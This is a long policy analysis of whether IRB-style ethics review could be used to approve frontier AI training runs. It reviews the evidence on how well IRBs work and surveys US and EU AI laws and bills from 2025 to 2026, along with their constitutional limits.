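An early review has to predict effects that nobody has yet seen, and the ESR's own leaders doubt that ordinary boards can do this. Waeiss and colleagues opposed a proposal to have IRBs consider harm to groups, arguing that the boards already have too much work and too little training, and that ethics committees are badly placed to anticipate downstream consequences.

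A specially chosen panel would know more but face the same problem. CASBS's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, a summary of a discussion at a Stanford research centre, distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. The social effects of a much more capable model are mostly a matter of uncertainty.

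When members cannot predict the effects, they may judge the work by whether they like it. At least one ESR panelist wanted to veto several projects, yet the panel eventually supported all 41. Some engineers feared that the ESR would start grading proposals on their contribution to society. One argued that ethically troubling subjects might need more research. The danger of members judging by personal preference would be greater at a national committee, because a researcher it turned down could not go to another funder.

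Defenders of societal review can reply that a committee doesn't need a precise forecast to ask for disclosure and precautions. One team under ESR review planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons, and nobody had to estimate how likely that was before asking what the team would do about it. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel urged them to do more. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR, which began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

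This reply is convincing when the precautions are minor compared with the project. It is less convincing when the only reliable precaution is to abandon the project, because someone then has to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. A medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with that judgement, and wanted the panel to "tell us how big the issues really are".

Researchers also rely on forecasts when they argue that a project should go ahead. A team developing software to interpret remote-sensing data said that authoritarian states already had the resources to build similar tools for surveillance, so its work added little risk. The panel noted that this argument assumed malicious users would prefer other data, but it let the project proceed without asking the team to respond. Anthropic made a similar prediction about its competitors when it dropped its commitment to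 pause training unilaterally.

A panel reviewing a frontier training run could ask the developer what misuse it expected, how it would protect the weights, and at what points it would stop to test the model. It could ask these questions without predicting how the model would change society. Refusing the run because of its social effects would require much stronger evidence, published criteria and a way to appeal. In the Stanford interviews, 11 researchers thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but five of them strongly preferred that it first give the team a chance to respond. The panel could likewise let a developer respond to its concerns before deciding. If the company would not explain how it would keep its weights from being stolen, the panel could refuse the run on that ground alone.

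## How well do IRBs work, and at what cost?

IRBs have operated for half a century, but no one has established how well they protect people. There is better evidence on their delays and conflicts of interest, though less than critics sometimes suggest. This matters because lawmakers setting up a committee with the power to refuse training runs could save time by copying the IRB's membership, rules and oversight.

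### Missing measurements

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports about 2,300 boards. OHRP and the FDA check whether boards follow the regulations, but neither had assessed whether the boards' reviews keep participants safe. Official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998.

Measuring how well an IRB protects participants is hard because their safety also depends on the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital's staff. A low injury rate therefore does not prove that the board did its job. Researchers have no validated measure of this protection, and they also lack basic numbers. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) quotes an earlier complaint that nobody could say how many people took part in each type of study in the United States or how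 many died because of the research.

HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to look for better measures. Officials consulted advisers and held a public meeting in October 2024, where experts discussed four possible approaches. GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new approach.

The government learns a little about the boards from inspections. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP completed 88 inspections, about seven a year, and reached roughly 5% of the boards it oversees. It had three or four staff working on compliance. About half of its routine inspections found that a board had broken the rules. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and found violations serious enough for official action in only 4%. The agencies classify their findings differently and examine different amounts of evidence. An OHRP team examines 30 to 50 studies and watches the board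 meet, while an FDA inspector samples up to three.

Even when a study ends badly, experts can disagree about whether the board was at fault. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave premature babies either a lower or a higher level of oxygen, both within professional guidelines. Babies given the lower level had fewer cases of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013, OHRP decided that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led the study, had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. OHRP then suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant. It was still finalising that guidance in January 2023.

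### Different answers to the same application

Researchers have studied IRBs a great deal but have not tested them properly. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) screened 4,234 titles and found 198 empirical studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way. Only seven studied research participants, whom the boards exist to protect.

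It is easier to check whether boards agree with each other. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) gathered the existing data, from 52 studies, on the burden review places on researchers. Boards that received identical protocols asked for different changes, some of which conflicted. Silberman and Kahn thought the evidence was too limited to estimate the total burden.

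*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* follows one hospital improvement study through the boards at 14 sites. Twelve boards gave it expedited review and two sent it to the full board. Eleven of the 14 required documented consent. The boards took similar amounts of time, averaging 14 days with a standard deviation of about six. The organisers attributed the similarities partly to the standard materials they had sent to every site. The sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, about three times as long as the boards took to approve them.

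Some variation in ethical review comes from the law, not the boards. According to *Ethics review roulette*, a trial of a leaflet for older patients needed no ethical review in Austria, France, Germany or Switzerland, but had to go to full committees in Britain, Belgium and Slovenia.

Disagreement between boards shows that they are inconsistent, but not which of them is right. Hunter discusses an international study whose researchers complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous, and points out that this committee might have been the only one to notice a real risk. A researcher could test whether boards catch real problems by planting a known flaw in a protocol and counting the boards that find it, but few have tried.

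*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews. In half the reviews, they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which is the central judgement that the regulations require. When a study posed more than minimal risk, they did not address how to reduce it in 21% of reviews. Some members may not have raised these points because they were satisfied on them before the meeting. Even so, the panels seem to have spent much of their effort on the consent form, which is the easiest document for an inspector to check.

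### How boards turned to paperwork

Sarah Babb, a sociologist, traces this emphasis to a few years of unusually harsh enforcement. In 1998 a House subcommittee investigated the boards after a report suggested that they were too overworked to protect people reliably. Between 1998 and 2002, according to IFP, the health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities. Duke lost its permission in 1999, and Johns Hopkins lost its permission in 2001.

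During a suspension, studies stop recruiting, participants cannot receive the treatments under test, and researchers cannot analyse or report their results (Undark, 2024). One faulty study can halt hundreds of sound ones, and a patient who was doing well on an experimental drug may lose access to it.

Inspectors in that period often looked for gaps in the records, such as a missing note of why a board had approved something. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff to do work that unpaid professors had once done. According to IFP's summary of Babb's account, the boards came to protect the institution's funding, and careful documentation displaced ethical discussion.

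IFP wants researchers to have more freedom to choose their board, so it has a reason to stress the failings of the current arrangement. But GAO's later findings fit Babb's explanation. In the letters it sent to boards after its most serious findings from 2010 to 2021, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Boards that wanted to avoid such a letter therefore had a reason to improve their paperwork.

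The new staff may also have improved the boards. A trained administrator is more likely than a busy surgeon to notice that a consent form omits a side effect. Babb's history explains why the paperwork grew, but it cannot show how much protection research subjects gained or lost, because nobody was measuring protection before 1998 either.

### Delay and expense

A multisite trial used to need approval from the board at every hospital taking part. Since January 2018, NIH has required most multisite trials it funds to use a single board. The INVESTED trial, which compared two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease, was an early test of this arrangement. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports that sites relying on the central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days at the others. The difference might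 partly reflect which hospitals were willing to give up their own review. Sites that relied on the central board also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, and some still repeated parts of the review themselves.

Other trials had similar trouble. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* explains that many sites in ADAPTABLE, a large trial of aspirin doses, could not fully hand over review because their institutions' policies differed. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a children's device trial that a shared board took 11 months to approve at the first hospital, then about a month at each later one. The initial delay would matter more to the developer of a new device than the time saved at later hospitals.

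*How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman, 2011) reports interviews with leaders of 34 boards and 12 other members and administrators. The interviewees generally supported local review, arguing that they knew the investigators and the surrounding community. They had an interest in protecting their own jobs, but a distant board may indeed not know, for example, that a surgeon has ignored conditions set by earlier boards.

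Adding reviewers can slow review further. In a trial of new scientific review committees at seven sites, the median IRB review lengthened from 24 to 30 days, according to *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research*. The committees were supposed to improve the science before the IRB saw it, and better science might justify the longer review.

The direct cost of IRB review is modest compared with the cost of a clinical trial. A 2005 survey of major medical centres by the bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman and his colleagues, summarised in Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman*, found that the boards cost a median of $741,920 a year to run, ranging from $171,014 to $4.7 million. A review cost about $400 at the busiest centres and $600 at the quietest.

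### Did delay kill thousands of heart patients?

The most alarming estimate of the cost of ethics rules comes from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for people with suspected heart attacks. British doctors could enrol a patient after briefly mentioning that the treatment was part of research, but American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients, while the United States, with a much larger population, recruited only about 400.

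Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, estimated that the trial would have finished eight months sooner if the Americans had recruited as many patients a month as the British. They then multiplied four numbers:

19,633 eligible American patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 deaths

Their published figure was 6,538; the small difference comes from rounding. The 5.6% is the absolute fall in the death rate, and the 75% is the eventual rise in the use of these drugs among eligible patients. The calculation assumes that earlier results would have moved the whole adoption process forward by eight months, and that the consent rules were the only reason American recruitment was slow. The true figure could be higher, because the eight-month estimate is based on the United States matching only Britain's total recruitment. Matching Britain's recruitment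 per head would have saved 20 months.

IFP cites the estimate when discussing the harm done by slow IRB reviews, but the eight months came from asking patients for fuller consent, not from waiting for a board. Hunter makes this objection and adds that researchers ought to obtain proper consent whether or not a regulator requires it. A form shorter than 1,750 words might still have served a frightened patient better. Hunter also notes that ISIS-2 was unusually successful, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that such dramatic results are rare.

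Hunter also argues, less convincingly, that review hardly reduces the total amount of research because researchers work on other projects while they wait. But if every trial finishes two months late, patients wait two months longer for every treatment that works, however busy the researchers have been. Review time therefore harms patients, though much less than the ISIS-2 figure suggests. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days back with the researchers.

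### Who pays the reviewer?

A university board judges colleagues whose grants help fund the university. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit. According to IFP, the university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy and depended on the company for substantial research funding, and its own faculty made up most of the oversight bodies.

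Rules against personal conflicts do not always work either. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions in which a quarter of those who reported a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected.

Independent boards don't face pressure from professors, but they depend on customers. Their share of investigational drug research grew to 48% in 2021, perhaps partly because the pandemic restricted research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Private equity firms bought and merged many of these boards. By 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed.

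Several experts told GAO that a board which must satisfy clients and investors may approve studies too readily. The boards reported safeguards such as keeping sales staff out of meetings and barring members from owning shares in the company. These safeguards stop sales staff from pressuring a member over a particular study, but a sponsor can still take its next trial to another board.

IFP argues that independent boards nevertheless do better. A university board may see a certain kind of complex trial once a year, while a commercial board sees hundreds and learns where they go wrong. Commercial boards are also fast. Two told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards based at institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few for a general comparison, but other evidence also points to faster commercial review. IFP found that commercial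 boards' fees were similar to those universities charge companies.

The evidence that specialist boards protect people better is much weaker. The FDA found serious violations in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% for all boards, which does not suggest that independent boards comply better. IFP would let academic researchers choose any qualified board, and expects competition to raise standards. But researchers have no reliable way to compare how well boards protect participants, so competition is likely to improve what they can easily compare, which is price and speed.

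### The fictitious device

In 2008 and 2009, GAO tested three commercial boards that its investigators had picked for their light paperwork. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how the investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled others that the FDA classed as posing a significant risk. The investigators sent all three boards a deliberately vague protocol.

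One board unanimously approved the protocol after minor edits, calling it "probably very safe" in its minutes. Nobody there had checked the company's false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. An employee of one later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had seen on that board.

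ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast said it had meant well but had been mistaken, and that it was reforming its reviews. It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox instead of an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. Because the research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. The investigators did register it with HHS, which listed it in an online directory and then approved the invented device company's assurance. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether such applications were true.

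Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial review fails, and GAO had chosen boards that looked easy to fool. Two of them still did their work well. GAO did not send the protocol to any university board, so the test cannot show whether commercial or university boards are safer.

### What the boards may prevent

These data would capture little of any deterrent effect. A researcher who knows that a board will read the plan may drop a dangerous idea or add a safeguard before applying. If Chester Southam had needed to tell a committee that he planned to inject patients with cancer cells without telling them, he might never have proposed it. Hunter mentions a study of committees' decision letters in which most of the harms prevented were fairly minor, but those letters could not include studies that researchers were deterred from proposing.

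Defenders can also point out that no American study begun under board review has caused a scandal on the scale of Tuskegee. The boards probably deserve some of the credit. But over the same decades, journals began to require evidence of ethics approval, medical schools taught research ethics, patients became more willing to question doctors, and the FDA could refuse data from improper trials. Many of these changes happened together, so we cannot separate their effects by looking at the history. Board approval has not prevented every serious failure. Kutz describes a man who died in a Texas drug trial in 2002 after the board failed to ensure that participants learned of the risks.

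### Lessons for a new review system

The designers of a new review system should decide how to test it before the first application arrives. A regulator could regularly send boards invented applications with known flaws, an idea GAO suggested in 2023, and publish how many each board caught. It could also randomly assign real applications to two review procedures and compare the decisions. This would be easy at the start but much harder once every institution had its own way of working.

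Each project should have one board whose decision binds every site. The timing evidence supports this, provided that institutions do not repeat the review themselves. But a shared board's mistake affects everyone who relies on it, so inspectors should visit it more often than a small local board. The FDA reached a similar conclusion after GAO's report. The agency found that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years.

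Inspectors should judge a sample of decisions as well as the minutes. This takes more staff than OHRP has ever had for inspections, and HHS told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its efforts to improve them. Penalties should start small and fall on the board or investigator at fault, because the threat of closing a whole institution's research encouraged universities to protect themselves first. Boards should also publish their reasons, with confidential details removed, so that other boards can follow their precedents, though nobody has shown that this makes decisions more consistent.

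Finally, the applicant should not choose the reviewer. A regulator could collect the fees and assign the board, which would let a specialist firm build experience without competing for the approval of the companies it judges. A sponsor could appeal a decision but could not switch to a more lenient board.

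## What do AI laws and bills require before training?

No law in force in the United States requires a developer to get permission before starting a frontier training run. The laws that cover frontier developers mostly require them to publish their safety policies, describe new models at release and report accidents. Lawmakers usually identify these developers by the amount of computation in a training run, and the common American threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A company can estimate a run's computation from the number of chips it has booked and how long it will use them, so a legal duty could apply before the run begins. So far, the few duties that apply this early only require the developer to give officials information.

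### Telling the government about a planned run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to explain how they protected the training process and the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information from industry.

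In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter on runs they planned to start within six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order would have given officials advance notice of runs, but not the power to refuse them.

The European Union has a similar duty in force, with a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the computation before the main run starts, so the Commission may receive the notice before training begins. American companies must comply if they offer the model in the EU.

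The Commission cannot respond to the notice by forbidding the run. Its strongest powers are to restrict a model on the market or order its withdrawal. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice that early. A voluntary code of practice covers some of this earlier period. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks during development as well as at release, and to complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, by which time a run can be well under way.

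### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have started a run intended to exceed that figure. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York's law also uses its revenue test only to define large developers.

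A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it need not cover the decision to train one.

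However, SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to get an outside review before every large training run and then skipped one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could avoid this by removing the promise before skipping the review, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on frameworks and reports. It also requires a large developer to file a statement of its identity and ownership before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement does not have to describe the planned training run. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the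 ban.

Illinois has become the third state with such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table sorts the main duties in California, New York and the EU by when they apply.

| When | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No notice or approval | Statement of identity and ownership | Notice within two weeks of knowing the run will pass 10^25 FLOP |
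| During training | Follow the published framework | Follow the published framework | Assess and reduce systemic risk, under the code |
| Before or during internal use | Framework must cover extensive internal use; risk summaries normally go to the state every three months | Framework must cover internal use | No separate approval |
| Before release | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model | Give the Commission a safety report, under the code |
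| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of a frontier run, so the American laws probably depend more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law openly than on fines. They also let developers set their own safety standards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* points out that publishing a framework does not guarantee that it is adequate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published this blueprint for a federal law in August 2026.

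### Is the administration preventing releases?

ARI also claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint cites no source alongside the claim, but the events of June and July 2026 support much of it.

On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting heavy regulation of AI companies. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified test of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the test would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting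 requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Export controls limit what companies may share with foreign nationals inside the United States as well as what they send abroad, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a service from everyone.

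Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department what legal authority it had used, how it had tested the models and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. They also asked whether other companies' models might face the same treatment, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, a limit it said the government had requested. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, but it accepts that the action against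 Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main complaint is that a president can decide these cases alone and in secret.

Officials restricted Anthropic's models after the public had access to them, and they delayed OpenAI's broad launch by 12 days. These two cases in a month do not quite show that the government was "regularly preventing" releases. But the practice seems to have continued, because in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

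ARI's claim about the criteria is better supported. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, although SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that companies could review it. The classified test only identifies which models are powerful enough to cover, and nobody has told the public what those models must do to win approval.

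Neither case involved a decision about training. Export controls could interfere with a training run indirectly, since AI companies employ many foreign nationals who need access to the technology. But the controls apply to sharing technology, so a company that trains a model in its own American data centre with suitably authorised staff isn't exporting anything.

In late September the administration returned to voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a plan for independent audits and strong internal controls. Because the commitment is only "morally binding", it gives auditors no legal power to delay a training run. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. They have also set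 January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The most important one for frontier developers began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill.

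Under the July version of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. Although this resembles a licence to train, the statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Officials would not learn from it how large the training run was, what the company expected the model to do or how it would protect the weights. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day.

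A well-funded newcomer could also start its first frontier run, and perhaps finish it, before it had to register. A company qualifies as a large frontier developer only once it has started training a frontier model, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It then has 90 days to file.

The rest of the July bill resembles the state laws but adds more checking. Large developers would have to publish a framework, pay for an annual independent audit, send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months. Most violations could carry penalties of up to $1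 million a day.

Officials could raise the computation threshold by regulation but could not lower it. They might want to raise it as 10^26 FLOP becomes cheap and common. But better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computation, and the law would not cover a dangerous model trained below the threshold until Congress amended it.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including inside the company developing it. Since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from development, the government might argue that an order could interrupt a training run. An order before the run would be much harder to justify, because there would be no model to suspend and no test result to cite.

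The July bill would also stop states from passing new laws on the same subjects. Trahan has since dropped that provision in a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original as pending in committee.

### Bills with more power over development

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which independent organisations assess advanced models and the government must approve them before release. A company would not need approval to begin a training run, though it might decide against an expensive one if it expected the government to refuse release.

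The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

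It would also give the government some control over development itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If CAISI capped computation, the most obvious input, a run above the cap would be illegal before it started. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

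The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would replace case-by-case review with a prohibition. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither this bill nor its rivals in the Senate had a timetable for a vote. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that state senators proposed a narrower ban on 7 December, a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself.

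ARI's blueprint would cover companies that had begun a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their frameworks and check whether the companies followed them. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development. If a company and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI thinks development should halt until they resolve the disagreement.

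In an emergency, senior officials could stop development, internal use or release for 72 hours, and would have to go to court within that time to extend the order. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Tests during a training run might produce such evidence, but it is unlikely to exist before the run starts. ARI also wants its standards to rest on demonstrated capabilities rather than hypothetical ones.

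| Proposal | Main control | Could anyone stop a run before it starts? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frameworks, audits and emergency orders | Only for failure to register |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No general power over training |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Testing before internal use or release | **Possibly**, through limits on computation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition and a pause | **Yes**, if the ban or pause covers it |
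| ARI blueprint | Federal standards and examinations | Only with evidence of imminent severe harm, or if the company's framework requires it |

Developers' own proposals concentrate on release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. The company could also release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The FDA, by contrast, can put a drug trial on hold. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

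Most lawmakers have probably tied requirements to release because there is then a model to test and a clear moment to act. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), likewise made participation in a federal testing programme a condition of deployment. But release can be too late to prevent internal misuse or theft of the weights. The SAFE draft and ARI's blueprint deal with internal use, though neither requires a developer to explain an ordinary training run to anyone before starting it.

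### Congress's power over self-funded training

The Common Rule rests mainly on Congress's power to spend. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Conditions on a grant must be clear and related to its purpose, and the recipient can refuse the money. A developer that pays for its own training run receives no grant, so Congress would need another power to regulate that run.

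The obvious source of congressional authority is the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court limited that power in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it allowed Congress to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such use as a whole could affect the national market. A frontier run is far closer to commerce than growing marijuana for personal use, since it uses expensive chips from abroad and usually produces something the company sells across the country.

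After *Raich*, a developer would have a weak argument that Congress can't regulate a model trained only for internal research, since internal models write software and speed up work on products that the company sells. The FRONTIER Act still guards against that argument, with definitions that repeatedly refer to models and companies in "interstate or foreign commerce".

States do not need the commerce power to regulate AI, but they can run into limits on regulating business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. California could use the same reasoning to set conditions for models offered in California. It would have more trouble forbidding a training run in a Texas data centre if nobody planned to offer the model in California.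 Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* discusses a December 2025 executive order that aims to override state AI laws, but a president generally needs an act of Congress to override state law.

### Would permission to train be censorship?

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle than the commerce power. Philip Hamburger, a law professor, argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that IRBs are unconstitutional because they license speech. A historian who wants to interview people for a study may have to submit her questions to a board, wait for permission and change what she asks. Hamburger compared this with seventeenth-century England, where printers needed a licence to publish. The people who drafted the First Amendment knew that history, and courts still distrust prior restraints, which stop speech in advance, more than penalties imposed afterwards.

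Hamburger's best point is that the definition of research makes the need for approval depend on the purpose of an inquiry, even when the risk to the person is the same. A journalist and a sociologist can ask the same person the same questions, yet only the sociologist needs a board's approval, because she hopes to produce generalizable knowledge. He did not think federal funding justified this requirement, because the government may not make people give up constitutional rights in return for money. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that principle in 2013, when it held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS.

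The usual reply to Hamburger is that boards regulate what researchers do to people. Injecting a patient does not become speech because the doctor plans to publish, and the government can attach conditions to work it pays for. This reply works well for drug trials but less well for interviews, where nearly everything the researcher does is speech. Courts have still left the Common Rule in place for decades.

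For AI, the first dispute is whether training is speech. Developers can point to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which the government required a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but other courts have also treated code as speech. Developers can also argue that they select the training text and shape what the model will say, much as an editor does. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information counts as speech, and a model's weights arguably contain information.

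The argument against treating training as speech is that a training run is a calculation nobody reads, and that it produces a file of numbers that can be used to break into computers as well as to write essays. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for copying DVDs was speech but upheld restrictions based on what it did when someone ran it. Courts also haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

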